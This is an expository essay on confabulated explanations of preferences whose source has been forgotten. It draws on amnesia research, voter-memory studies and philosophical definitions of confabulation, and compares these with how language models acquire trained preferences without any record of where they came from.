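# Confabulated reasons for preferences whose source has been forgotten

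## How a like or dislike can outlast the memory of its cause

People can keep a like or dislike after losing every memory of the events that produced it. The clearest examples come from patients with severe amnesia. *The feeling of what happens*, by the neurologist Damasio, describes one such patient, David, who could not learn any new fact. In the facility where he had lived for most of twenty years, David went to certain people when he wanted a cigarette or a cup of coffee, and never approached others. He did not know any of their names or whether he had met them before. In a later controlled experiment, Damasio and his colleague Daniel Tranel confirmed that David came to prefer a stranger who had treated him kindly over one who had been brusque.

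David cannot recall the events that led him to prefer one person to another. When asked to explain such a preference, some patients like him say that they do not know, and others give a reason. Healthy people also explain choices whose causes they did not notice, and language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, generate explanations when asked about preferences that their training produced. A reason is confabulated if the speaker offers it sincerely, without adequate grounds and without recognising that it is a guess.

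### Explicit and implicit memory

Psychologists divide long-term memory into two broad kinds. Explicit (or declarative) memory covers facts and events that a person can consciously recall, such as the capital of China or last night's dinner. Implicit (or non-declarative) memory covers skills, habits and emotional responses that come from experience and show in behaviour whether or not the person can recall how they arose. In *Voting without Remembering* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014), the political scientist Jason Coronel gives the example of people who can type a password but could not recite it.

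A person with anterograde amnesia can no longer form new explicit memories. Clinicians call the amnesia dense when the person retains almost nothing new. The best-known case is H.M., who had brain surgery to control his epileptic seizures. The textbook chapter *Amnesia* recounts that from then until his death in 2008, he could not remember a conversation from a few minutes earlier, or that his father had died. The operation left his general intelligence intact, and he could hold information in mind for as long as he attended to it.

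Implicit memory often survives in amnesic patients, and it can preserve aversions as well as skills. In the classic demonstration, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his palm before shaking hands with an amnesic patient. As Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) retell the story in *Emotion-based learning*, the patient refused to shake his hand the next day but had no conscious recollection of the incident.

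Two types of amnesia come up repeatedly in research on confabulation. Hippocampal amnesia follows damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new explicit memories. Loss of oxygen, encephalitis or surgery can cause this damage, and patients with no other damage can usually reason about as well as before. Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often after years of heavy drinking. It damages the thalamus and nearby structures in the middle of the brain, and it often comes with damage to the frontal lobes, which help people check what comes to mind before they assert it. So if a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome gives a false reason for liking someone, memory loss may be only part of the explanation.

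David fits neither type neatly. His brain damage includes the hippocampus and the amygdala (a cluster of nuclei involved in emotion) on both sides, along with parts of the frontal lobes. Tranel and Damasio (1993), who call him Boswell in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, concluded that the brain can link a new person with a good or bad feeling without any of the destroyed regions. They also concluded that only a patient this badly affected can show the link in isolation, because any remaining factual memory will mix with the feeling and influence the choice.

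Not every amnesic patient acquires preferences in this way. Turnbull and colleagues review studies that used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and learn which decks pay off in the long run. One profoundly amnesic man, SL, did about as well as healthy players over three weeks, although he could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. In a second study, only two of eleven amnesic patients developed a preference among the decks, and in a third, none of five patients with hippocampal damage came to prefer the better ones. David may have succeeded where most of these patients failed because the people in his experiment behaved the same way at every meeting, whereas the decks mix wins with losses. SL's results show that it is possible to learn from mixed outcomes without explicit memory, but he looks like a rare case.

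### Losing the source and keeping the feeling

Source amnesia means retaining what one has learned but forgetting how, when or from whom one learned it. Mild forms are universal. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say who told them. This seldom matters for a fact, since anyone can check it without knowing where it came from. A like or dislike is harder to check. If a woman distrusts her dentist and has forgotten why, she can look for faults in the dentist now, but whatever she finds may have nothing to do with what originally caused her distrust.

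People can forget what caused an emotion within minutes and still feel it. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad film clips, and in a second experiment happy ones, to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five patients took part, and they took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended. Most recalled only a few details and some recalled none, while healthy subjects remembered roughly six to eight times as much. The patients also rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, after the memory test and about half an hour later. All five still felt the emotion at the last rating. One woman, who had cried for several minutes, could not recall any details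 of the sad films but stayed sad for well over half an hour.

The sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy subjects. Feinstein suggested that it lingered because the patients did not know what had caused it and so could not deal with it. This is plausible but untested. The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out that the researchers could have told the patients why they were sad and watched whether the feeling faded. One patient's account fits Feinstein's suggestion. She told an interviewer that she simply accepted good feelings, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why."

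A mood, unlike a preference, need not be about anyone or anything in particular, and the experiment tracked mood for little more than half an hour. David's likes and dislikes were about particular people and were consistent enough in daily life for others to notice.

### The running evaluation

Healthy people also forget the sources of their preferences, and one explanation is that they never needed to remember them. On this account, a person who meets someone new forms an overall liking at once, adjusts it with each new piece of information, and then forgets the information but keeps the liking. The idea of this running evaluation comes from social psychology. Political scientists later used it to explain how people choose between candidates, and they call it an on-line or running tally.

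Suppose that a man meets his new neighbour five times, and each meeting changes a running total of how much he likes him. The neighbour carries a heavy parcel upstairs for him (+3), plays loud music (−2), tells a good joke (+1), forgets to return a ladder (−1) and brings soup when he is ill (+2), which leaves a total of 3. A year later the man has forgotten all five meetings, but the total is still 3 and he is glad to see the neighbour. He cannot work out from the total why he likes him, because a single kindness worth 3 points would have produced the same result, as would a large favour worth 5 followed by an insult worth −2.

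Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, tested the idea on adults from Long Island. The subjects rated a long list of policies and personal characteristics without knowing which candidate each would belong to. They then read a one-page fact sheet about two invented candidates for Congress, each with seven positions on issues. Between 1 and 31 days later, an interviewer reached 211 of the 356 subjects by telephone and asked how much they liked each candidate and what they remembered. About 54 percent could not name a single issue that either candidate had addressed. Yet most of those who had also rated the candidates on the first day still knew which one they liked.

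Because the researchers knew what each person had read, they could compare how well liking for a candidate was predicted by all the positions on the sheet and by the few the person still remembered. The remembered positions predicted it less well, although they should have predicted it better if people work out their likings from memory. The correlation between a subject's liking for a candidate and their earlier ratings of all that candidate's positions was 0.28 for the Democrat and 0.38 for the Republican. For the remembered positions alone, the figures were 0.24 and 0.19. None of these correlations is strong, and much of the liking came from party loyalty. But once the researchers took party and the full fact sheet into account, the remembered positions added little to the prediction.

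Lodge and colleagues also suspected that voters who have to give reasons often search their memory for points that fit a liking they already have for a candidate. Their data partly supported this. Subjects who liked the Democrat tended to remember positions of his that they approved of, but the effect only approached statistical significance, and there was no such effect for the Republican.

The pure form of the theory has not held up in every test. *You Must Remember This* (2001) used a more realistic simulated campaign, in which candidates competed for votes as information came in. It found that memory played an important part in voters' decisions in every case, which supported a mixed model. A healthy person who explains a preference is therefore likely to have both a running evaluation and some true memories of how the preference formed, and may be unable to tell how much of the preference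 those memories account for.

In *Remembering and Voting*, Coronel, Duff and colleagues (2012) showed four amnesic patients photographs of fictitious candidates along with the candidates' positions on political issues. One candidate was always closest to the patient's own views, as recorded in an earlier survey. After a distracting task, the patients could not remember which candidate held which positions, but they still consistently voted for the one closest to their views. Coronel proposes that they had kept their emotional responses to the candidates and voted on those. With only four patients, the study cannot show how common this ability is, but it shows that a preference can continue to reflect good reasons that the person can no longer state.

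### How a preference gets into a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It writes by choosing one of the likely continuations, adding it to the text and calculating again. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each part of the calculation affects the others. A large model has many billions of weights.

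Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, shifts the weights slightly to make the words that came next more likely. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as exemplary answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers. A person, another model or an automatic check scores each answer, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

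After training, the developer normally leaves the model's weights as they are, and conversations with users do not change them. The context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, varies between conversations. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any supplied documents and the model's replies so far. A new conversation begins without the previous one unless the software copies parts of it, or notes about it, into the new window.

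A preference can therefore exist in a model's weights with nothing in the context window to account for it. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and chooses between writing a poem and tidying a spreadsheet, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of choosing the poem. Before training, w is 0 and the probability is 50 percent. Scorers happen to give higher marks to the answers in which the model picked the poem, and over many small steps training raises w to 2. The model now picks the poem about 88 percent of the time. This is a trained disposition, a stable tendency that comes from changes to the weights and not from text in the current conversation. As with the man's feelings about his neighbour, the history can't be recovered from the result. Twenty steps of 0.1 and four steps of 0.5 both bring w to 2, and that value contains no record of the answers or the marks.

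Real models' weights hold far more detail than one sum, and models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. But a model can recite a passage without remembering the occasion on which it changed the weights, much as a person can recite a poem without remembering learning it. A model's training text may also include general accounts of how developers train language models, and the model may say on that basis that a preference comes from reinforcement learning. That may well be true, but the model then knows it in the way that David could know about his week of experiments if a nurse told him. The developer may have logs of the scored answers, as Damasio had records of who had treated David well, but the model can't consult them unless someone puts them into the context window.

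The two cases also differ in that David lost an ability he once had, while a standard language model never had memories of its training episodes. The model has therefore "forgotten" the source of its preference only in a loose sense.

Asking someone why they prefer something assumes that they can know the reason. David can draw on the face in front of him, perhaps a faint feeling about it, and what he knows about people in general. A healthy voter can draw on a running evaluation and a few memories, some of which may have come to mind only because they fit that evaluation. A language model can draw on its weights, the text in its context window, and the many reasons people have written down for preferring one thing to another. Any of them could give a fluent, sensible answer that is wrong about where the preference came from.

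## What makes a stated reason a confabulated one

### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks "Why do you prefer A?" may want to know the preference's origin, meaning the past events that produced it. They may want to know its operative basis, meaning the features or considerations that drive the choice now. Or they may want a justification, which is anything that would make the preference reasonable, whether or not it helped to cause or sustain it.

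Suppose a woman began to distrust her dentist ten years ago, when he started drilling before the anaesthetic had worked, and has since forgotten the appointment. His brisk way of talking is what puts her off today. She also knows that he missed two cavities, but she distrusted him just as much before she found that out. If she says she distrusts him because he missed two cavities, she gives a sound justification but is wrong about both the origin and the operative basis of her distrust. If she says she can't stand the way he talks, she is right about the operative basis but wrong about the origin, and her justification is weak. If she says he once hurt her, she is right about the origin, but she has no grounds for saying so unless someone has told her.

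We can find the operative basis of a preference by asking what would change it. If she relaxed when the dentist slowed down, but learning that the cavities had never existed made no difference to her, then she distrusted him because of his manner rather than the cavities. This test can't show whether her distrust is reasonable, nor can it recover the origin, which takes a record or a witness.

Some disputes about confabulation arise because a researcher asks one of these questions and the subject answers another. The philosopher Constantine Sandis argues that this happened in an experiment reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and then explained their choice. The pairs were identical, and people tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They credited qualities such as softness, and nobody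 mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices.

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) replies that a shopper's reason, in the ordinary sense, is the consideration she acts on, which he calls an agential reason. The position of the stockings may explain why the right-hand pair looked better to her, but she acted on the thought that it was better. The colour of a package can be the reason she chooses a product without being her reason for choosing it, just as mad cow disease can be the reason a cow dies but not the cow's reason for dying. In another of his examples, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief is false and comes from a bias against women that Frank has never noticed. On Sandis's account, Frank is wrong about the typing and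 unaware of the bias, but he reports his own reason correctly.

An operative basis can therefore have two layers, the consideration that a person acts on and the influence that made it look convincing. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, shows how much turns on this with three imaginary shoppers who all say that they chose the right-hand stockings because they were the brightest:

- Sylvia believed that they were the brightest and chose them for that. Her explanation is accurate, although her belief about the stockings is false.
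- Roberto chose them because of where they lay, and brightness played no part. He confabulates.
- Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request for a justification and names a quality that would normally make stockings worth choosing. She isn't describing what moved her. Her justification still fails, because the pairs are identical.

A fourth shopper, Freya, chooses between two different nightgowns. She takes the right-hand one because of its position but says she chose it because it was softer. It really is softer, but she is wrong about why she chose it.

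Sandis thinks ordinary people are usually like Sylvia. Bortolotti accepts that some of them may be, but thinks Roberto is a better model of what happened in the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave their reasons only after choosing, and a Sylvia and a Roberto would have used the same words, so their answers fit both readings. Bortolotti also points out that Sylvia may not know that she would have found a different pair brightest if it had been on the right. Sylvia has told the truth about her choice, but she is as unaware as Roberto of the influence of position.

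### From false memories to ill-grounded claims

The word "confabulation" began as a name for a memory symptom. In the early 1900s, the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke used it for the false memories that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome reported. Researchers later extended it to people who deny that they are paralysed or blind, to patients whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, and to healthy people (Hirstein, 2009, *Introduction*). The traditional definition of a confabulation is a false report about a memory. Broader definitions don't require it to be about a memory, but often still require it to be false. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* (2013) quotes one from the psychiatrist Berrios, who defines a confabulation as an "inaccurate or false narrative purporting to convey information about world or self".

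Hirstein finds fault with all three parts of the traditional definition, which treats a confabulation as a false verbal report about a memory. Suppose a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome has named the wrong day four times in a row and now says, correctly, that it is Tuesday. He produced all five answers in the same way, so it seems arbitrary to call only the first four confabulations. A confabulation also doesn't have to be a verbal report, because researchers have used the word for patients who added features to a drawing they were copying from memory. Many of the claims Korsakoff patients make don't go back to any real memory, and the memory requirement excludes cases that look very similar. For example, when an experimenter flashes a command to the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, the left hand obeys. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, has not received the command, and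 the patient makes up a reason for the movement.

Hirstein's own definition, which he first set out in 2005, is about the grounds for a claim. A person confabulates if and only if she meets six conditions:

1. She makes a claim, which may be in words, a drawing or a gesture.
2. She believes it.
3. Her thought is ill-grounded.
4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know.
6. She is confident.

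In one of Hirstein's examples, a man who retired twenty years ago says, when asked about yesterday, that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. He believes this and says it without hesitation. His thought is ill-grounded because his memory is damaged, and he doesn't notice because the brain processes that normally check a memory before a person asserts it have also failed. Hirstein's fourth condition refers to this second failure. The fifth adds a norm, that the man should know better, in the sense that he would if those processes were working. Murray and Finocchiaro's *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* quotes a passage from Hirstein's book in which he compares this use of "should" to saying that a car in perfect order should move down the road.

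Definitions of this kind are called epistemic because they refer to belief, evidence and knowledge, not the state of the brain. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, explain that confabulation occurs in many conditions and in healthy people, that its neural basis probably varies, and that no single theory accounts for all of it. They argue that an epistemic definition can cover every case because it describes only what the speaker claims and on what grounds, but they conclude that the existing ones do not give sufficient conditions.

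Bortolotti, in *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis*, describes a healthy shopper who takes the nightgown on her right and says that its colour is subtler than that of the other one, which is identical. She believes this, but her belief is ill-grounded, and she should have known that because both nightgowns were in front of her. If she is also confident, she meets all six of Hirstein's conditions without having anything wrong with her brain. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the definition to pick out a disorder, but it is useful for comparing patients with healthy people, because it means that both can confabulate for different underlying reasons.

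Other definitions leave out the clinical element. Bortolotti quotes one by Coltheart and Turner (2009), on which a person confabulates if she doesn't know the answer to a question, gives one anyway, and doesn't intend to deceive. This covers only provoked confabulation, since someone has to ask. In Bortolotti's own account, everyday confabulation about choices and attitudes has two necessary features: the person doesn't know some key causes of the choice, and she makes an ill-grounded claim about its causes. She often also commits herself to some further unsupported belief, as Roberto does about the brightness of the stockings, but this isn't necessary, and Freya confabulates without doing so.

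### A working definition and its critics

For preferences, four conditions are together enough to make a speaker's reason a confabulated one.

*She explains her own preference.* She has to be making a claim about what produced the preference or what drives it now. Swati makes no such claim, so she doesn't confabulate. Anyone who reserves the word for false memories would reject this condition, because a statement about one's reasons need not report a memory. The philosopher John Doris also keeps the word for clinical cases and, as Murray and Finocchiaro note, calls the faulty justifications of healthy people "rationalizations". Sandis would object for a different reason. He thinks a person who correctly states the consideration she acted on has answered the question, even if she knows nothing of the influences behind it. But he accepts that people confabulate when they had no reason at all.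 His examples include subjects acting on a hypnotist's instruction, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, and people who defend a picture that an experimenter secretly substituted for the one they chose.

*She is sincere.* No definition discussed so far counts a deliberate deception as a confabulation. This condition is hard to apply to a language model, since it is unclear whether a model believes anything. For most purposes, a model can be called sincere in a weaker sense if it isn't playing a role or following an instruction to mislead, and if it gives much the same explanation when nothing in its context window favours a particular answer.

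*She lacks adequate grounds.* Berrios's definition also requires the explanation to be inaccurate. A shopper has adequate grounds if she remembers weighing softness against price, or if she has noticed that she puts a nightgown back whenever it feels rough. She lacks them if she knows only that people generally like soft nightgowns, because someone who had never entered the shop could say the same. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, even when they turn out to be right. If so, many true everyday explanations count as confabulated. Requiring falsity as well would avoid this result, but whether an answer was confabulated would then depend on luck. It is better to accept that grounds come in degrees and that a firm, specific claim needs stronger grounds than a vague one.

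*She does not recognise that it is a guess.* Hirstein adds the condition that she should know her thought is ill-grounded. Murray and Finocchiaro object that this makes confabulation a malfunction by definition, whereas they think that in healthy people it comes from mental processes that are working properly. Bortolotti and Cox have a different objection. In *Confabulatory explanations*, a discussion on the Brains blog, Bortolotti mentions that they applied a version of "ought implies can" to Hirstein's definition. On this version, nobody is obliged to know what she has no means of finding out. A shopper who has never heard of position effects can't discover one by thinking about her choice, although she could have seen that the stockings were identical by looking again. So "should know" fits her false belief about the stockings, but hardly fits her ignorance of what caused her choice.

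Hirstein's sixth condition, that the speaker is confident, is also open to doubt. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, argue that people who confabulate about their own minds typically do so with low confidence. If they are right, the condition excludes most everyday cases. Low confidence is still different from knowing that one is guessing. A witness, for example, can hesitate over a face and yet believe she remembers it. But without the confidence condition, there is no sharp line between a hesitant confabulation and a guess that the speaker half admits to.

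The fluency of an explanation doesn't show whether it is grounded. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model try to make computer programs run faster and explain each change. The changes worked 72 percent of the time, but the stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. The model's explanation for one change was that it would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In a second task, adjusting the settings used to train neural networks, 90 percent of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 percent of the changes worked. The explanations were equally coherent whether they were right or wrong. They were about computer hardware and training runs, not the model's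 own preferences, so they are not confabulated reasons in the sense defined here.

### Lies, guesses, false memories and rationalisations

A liar believes that what he says is untrue. Patients who confabulate have an obvious motive to lie, since they would like to seem healthy, but Hirstein says the researchers who study them agree that they aren't lying deliberately. Bortolotti also counts a claim as deceit if the speaker knows it is ill-grounded, even if he doesn't know it is false. So a man who can't remember why he dislikes a colleague and makes up an incident to end the conversation is lying, even if something similar did happen.

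An acknowledged guess can have the same content as a confabulated reason. Someone who says "I suppose I like him because he was kind to me once" is making a sensible guess. If he has no memory of any kindness but says "I like him because he was kind to me once" and believes he is stating a fact, he is confabulating. Telling the two apart depends largely on words such as "suppose" and "probably", which a transcript may leave out and which some people add to everything they say out of politeness.

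False memories overlap with confabulated reasons. Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with frontal lobe damage who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. When asked how he came to have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. His first answer is wrong about his past, and his second is an invention that makes the first one fit. In a healthy person, a false memory may provide real grounds for a wrong explanation. Suppose a man says he dislikes dogs because one bit him when he was six. He seems to remember it vividly, but the dog actually bit his cousin. His explanation is mistaken but not confabulated, because he has the sort of evidence people reasonably rely on. It would be confabulated if the bite had come to mind only because he was searching for something to say.

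In a motivated rationalisation, the speaker has something to gain from believing the reason. Bortolotti imagines a company director who prefers a job candidate called Tim to an equally good one called Arya because of a racial bias that she is unaware of. The director says that Tim was more confident and had more experience. At a training workshop she learns how such biases work, but she thinks of herself as an egalitarian, so she refuses to accept that she has one and keeps giving the same explanation. Her explanation is both a rationalisation and a confabulation. Roberto's is only a confabulation, because he has nothing to gain from thinking that he chose his stockings for their brightness. The distinction is less clear if *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) is right that all confabulation is motivated by the desire to have met an obligation to know and state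 the reasons for one's attitudes. On that account, Roberto is also protecting something, though only his standing as someone who knows his own mind.

If a speaker offers a reason only as a justification, it is not confabulated, however bad it is. But people seldom say whether they are justifying a view or explaining what led them to it. Sandis suggests asking whether the person would have acted the same way whatever she took her reason to be. If so, the reason was idle. His example of idle reasons comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people said it was wrong. They gave one reason after another, such as the risk of a baby, dropped each one when the interviewer showed that it didn't apply, and kept their verdict. Sandis concludes that they held it for no reason,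 although it had causes. Their reasons failed as arguments against incest, but were confabulated only if people meant them as an account of what had led them to the verdict.

### Hard cases

A stated reason can be true and still be confabulated. Murray and Finocchiaro consider a patient with Capgras syndrome who insists that an impostor has replaced her son. They say her claim would still be a confabulation if an impostor really had replaced him but she had no evidence of it. The same holds for preferences. Suppose an amnesic patient likes a nurse because she was kind to him last week. He has forgotten the kindness, but he correctly says that he likes her because she has been kind to him. His answer is confabulated if he gave it only because kindness is the usual reason for liking a nurse, since he would have said the same of a nurse he liked because she reminded him of his sister. But if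 he noticed a warm feeling towards her and concluded that she had probably treated him well, he inferred the reason from evidence, because the kindness did cause the feeling. That inference becomes a confabulation only if he mistakes the conclusion for a memory. To tell whether a true answer is confabulated, an observer therefore has to know how the speaker arrived at it, which is much harder to discover than whether it is true.

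Someone who says "I just like it" is usually not confabulating a reason, because they are reporting a preference without giving a reason for it. That may be the most accurate thing they could do. Bortolotti asks when people ought to be able to explain a choice, and it is hard to see why they should be able to explain their choice of ice cream flavour. Sandis's account also allows that a preference can have causes even if the person holds it for no reason. The phrase can still carry a false claim. A shopper who says "I just like this pair, and where it was on the table had nothing to do with it" has no grounds for denying that influence. It is disputed whether a flat "no reason" implies such a denial. Sandis would take it to mean only that no consideration moved the speaker, while a psychologist looking for causes may hear it as a mistake.

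A feature can become the operative basis of a preference after the preference has formed. Suppose a man started walking to work by the canal because a friend lived there. The friend moved away years ago, and he has forgotten that she was the reason. He now takes that route for the trees, and would go another way if the council felled them. When he says he prefers the route because of the trees, he is wrong about the origin of his preference but right about its operative basis, and his experience of the walk gives him grounds for what he says. He is confabulating only if he adds that the trees are why he started. The case is less clear if the trees meant nothing to him until a colleague asked about his route, he named them because they sounded plausible, and he then began to enjoy them. His answer was confabulated when he first gave it, but a year later he can repeat it word for word and be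 right. A definition based only on the words, or only on the origin of the preference, could not distinguish the two answers.

### Forgotten evidence

Philosophers have long debated whether a belief is still justified after the believer has forgotten the evidence for it. The best-known example is Alvin Goldman's from 1999, which *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) discusses at length. Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her health. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has come across no other evidence either way. Goldman holds that her belief is still justified because she acquired it properly. He then changes the source to the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and holds that her belief is not justified, even though her present state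 of mind could be the same in both cases. If both verdicts are correct, the justification for a belief can depend on past events that the believer can no longer recall.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply that Sally does have present grounds. She seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, and that experience is some evidence. She has probably also picked up new evidence, since the value of broccoli is common knowledge. But she has the same experience of seeming to remember when her source was the tabloid, so it ought to justify her belief in that case too. Michael Huemer had made the point with a person who adopts a belief through wishful thinking and by the next day has forgotten how he came by it. It would be odd if forgetting could turn an unjustified belief into a justified one. Sakuragi tries to defend the view that justification depends only on the present. He argues that a person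 who keeps a belief after losing the evidence for it does so through a set of related dispositions, which in the good case also provide current grounds. He adds that Goldman's pair of examples obscures a difference between forgetting good evidence and forgetting bad evidence.

In 1986, Gilbert Harman argued that people can't reasonably be expected to keep a record of what supports each belief, because they take in far too much evidence and trying would clutter their minds. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) takes up this argument and adds that people keep most of their beliefs, rational or not, after forgetting what they were first based on. Harman's rule is that a person may keep a belief unless she comes to think that her reasons for it were no good. By that rule, Sally may keep her belief about broccoli in both versions of the story, so long as nothing leads her to suspect the source. Goldman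 asked whether her belief is justified, while Harman asked whether she has to give it up, so they can give different answers about the tabloid case without contradicting each other.

Preferences can have the same structure. The amnesic voters whom Coronel and his colleagues studied are like the Sally who read the *New York Times*, since they had good reasons for favouring a candidate, forgot the reasons and kept the preference. A voter who came to favour a candidate because of a flattering photograph, and then forgot the photograph, is like the Sally who read the tabloid. If both explain their vote by saying that the candidate is honest, and neither has any evidence that he is, both explanations are confabulated, even though one preference has a much better history than the other. Sally's belief may also be justified while her account of its source is confabulated. If she says "I must have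 read it somewhere", she has drawn a reasonable conclusion, but if she says that her doctor told her, and believes this only because doctors do say such things, she has confabulated the source.

The comparison is limited because Sally can look up whether broccoli is healthy, but nothing comparable would show that liking a canal path is incorrect.

It is also disputed how a person should respond on learning that the grounds for a belief were bad. In debriefing experiments, researchers give people false information, such as an invented test score, and later tell them it was false. Many still believe what the score led them to believe about themselves. Harman's argument seems to imply that this can be rational, since people don't keep track of which beliefs rested on the score. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) disagrees, without requiring people to keep track of their original evidence.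 It treats the debriefing as a positive reason to think the grounds were bad, and under Harman's own rule, people should give up a belief when they have such a reason. The woman with the dentist would be in the same position if she believed he was careless and then learned that a different dentist had hurt her. She would have a reason to drop the belief, but a rule about beliefs does not settle whether she should also stop disliking him.

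## What amnesic patients say about likes and dislikes they cannot trace

A common claim is that amnesic patients make up reasons for preferences whose source they have forgotten. Sandis, for example, includes patients with Korsakoff's syndrome among people who had no reason for what they did and confabulate one. To test the claim, a researcher has to give a patient some cause to like or dislike a person, confirm that the patient has forgotten it, and then ask why the patient prefers one person to another.

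Several teams have taken the first two steps. They wanted to know whether a preference can form without conscious memory, and asking patients to choose between photographs is enough to show that. Their work reveals a good deal about what amnesic patients come to prefer but much less about how they explain those preferences. The few well-known answers patients have given provide little support for the common claim.

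### How researchers created the preferences

In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985), the psychologists Johnson, Kim and Risse showed patients with Korsakoff's syndrome photographs of two men, along with made-up biographies that presented one as good and the other as bad. About 20 days later, the patients could recall virtually nothing from the biographies, but 78 percent preferred the good man, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. They also rated the bad man less favourably.

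Two control groups of similar age and education did the same tasks. One consisted of alcoholics without Korsakoff's syndrome, so the researchers could separate the effects of the syndrome from those of heavy drinking. The patients' ratings of the two men were less extreme than the controls'. The patients may have learned less from the biographies, or the controls may have still remembered parts of them and added these to whatever general impression they had kept.

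In an earlier experiment with the same people, Johnson and colleagues played unfamiliar melodies and, five minutes later, asked which they preferred from a mixture of old and new ones. Hearing a melody before increased the patients' and controls' liking for it equally, although the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard. The controls' better memory gave them no better justification for their preference, because having heard a tune before is hardly a reason to prefer it. In the experiment with the two men, by contrast, a control who remembered that one of them had behaved badly could give an excellent reason for preferring the other, but the patients had forgotten that reason.

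Tranel and Damasio used real encounters instead of biographies. Over five days, in random order and for fixed periods, David spent time with three people. One was warm and rewarded him whether or not he asked for anything. Another was neutral. The third was curt, refused every request and made him do a tedious memory task that researchers had devised for monkeys. Afterwards David looked at sets of four photographs, each including one of the three, and said whom he would go to for help. Damasio reports that David chose the kind person more than 80 percent of the time, the neutral person no more often than chance (25 percent), and the unpleasant one almost never. Turnbull and colleagues give the figure for the kind person as almost 80 percent.

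The researchers chose a young and beautiful neuropsychologist to play the unpleasant person. David liked the company of such women, and Damasio wanted to see whether her looks would make up for her behaviour, but they didn't. Someone who knew David's tastes and saw only the photographs would probably have guessed that he would approach her.

Todorov and Olson, in *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*, also studied the effects of both appearance and past behaviour. They showed people trustworthy-looking and untrustworthy-looking faces, each with a description of something good or bad the person had done. The participants later rated the same faces for trustworthiness, likeability and competence, and chose between pairs of them. Healthy young and older adults, and a patient with damage to the hippocampus, judged the faces more favourably if they had seen them with descriptions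 of good behaviour. Two other patients, whose damage extended into the left amygdala and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe), showed little sign of having learned anything about the faces. All three patients still preferred the trustworthy-looking faces.

### Patients who did not acquire the preference

David's case is hard to reconcile with that result. His damage included the amygdala on both sides and the front of the temporal lobes, yet he learned whom to approach, possibly because he met the people face to face over several days. A smile or a refusal can affect someone directly, whereas a sentence about a stranger's conduct has to be understood and then linked to a photograph. This explanation remains a conjecture because nobody has tested David on the same task as Todorov and Olson's patients.

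Another conflicting case comes from fear conditioning, in which an unpleasant event repeatedly follows a neutral signal. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, a review, describes three patients whom Bechara and colleagues studied. One, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, came to react to the signal but did not learn that the unpleasant event followed it. Another, with damage to the amygdala, learned this but did not react. The third, with damage to both structures, did neither. David's brain is most like the third patient's.

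The patient with amygdala damage showed almost the opposite pattern to David. That patient could have correctly explained why someone might dread the signal, but did not dread it. Turnbull and colleagues describe something similar in people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. When they played the Iowa Gambling Task, some of them could say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. A person can therefore know a good reason for a preference without having the preference, as well as the reverse.

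The evidence from gambling is also weaker than it seems. In 2006, Turnbull and Evans tested SL, a man with amnesia after a stroke, in three weekly sessions, and in one of them he did much better than healthy players. But they changed the pattern of rewards between sessions, so a liking left over from the previous week could have led him to the wrong deck. His scores therefore show that he could learn afresh each time while forgetting the individual wins and losses, but not that he kept a preference for three weeks. The same caution may apply to Mr A, a man with Alzheimer's disease and very poor memory for recent events, who also performed above chance in each of three weekly sessions with the same design.

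Turnbull and Evans also showed SL a list of word pairs 40 times. He never recalled a single pair, but he recognised them remarkably well. They suggested that he had stored an emotion with each pair, so that "rose–bag" felt good and "elephant–glass" felt bad, or that he had come to like what he had seen before. On either account, SL recognised the pairs by something like a feeling, and he might not have been able to say more than that if asked how he knew.

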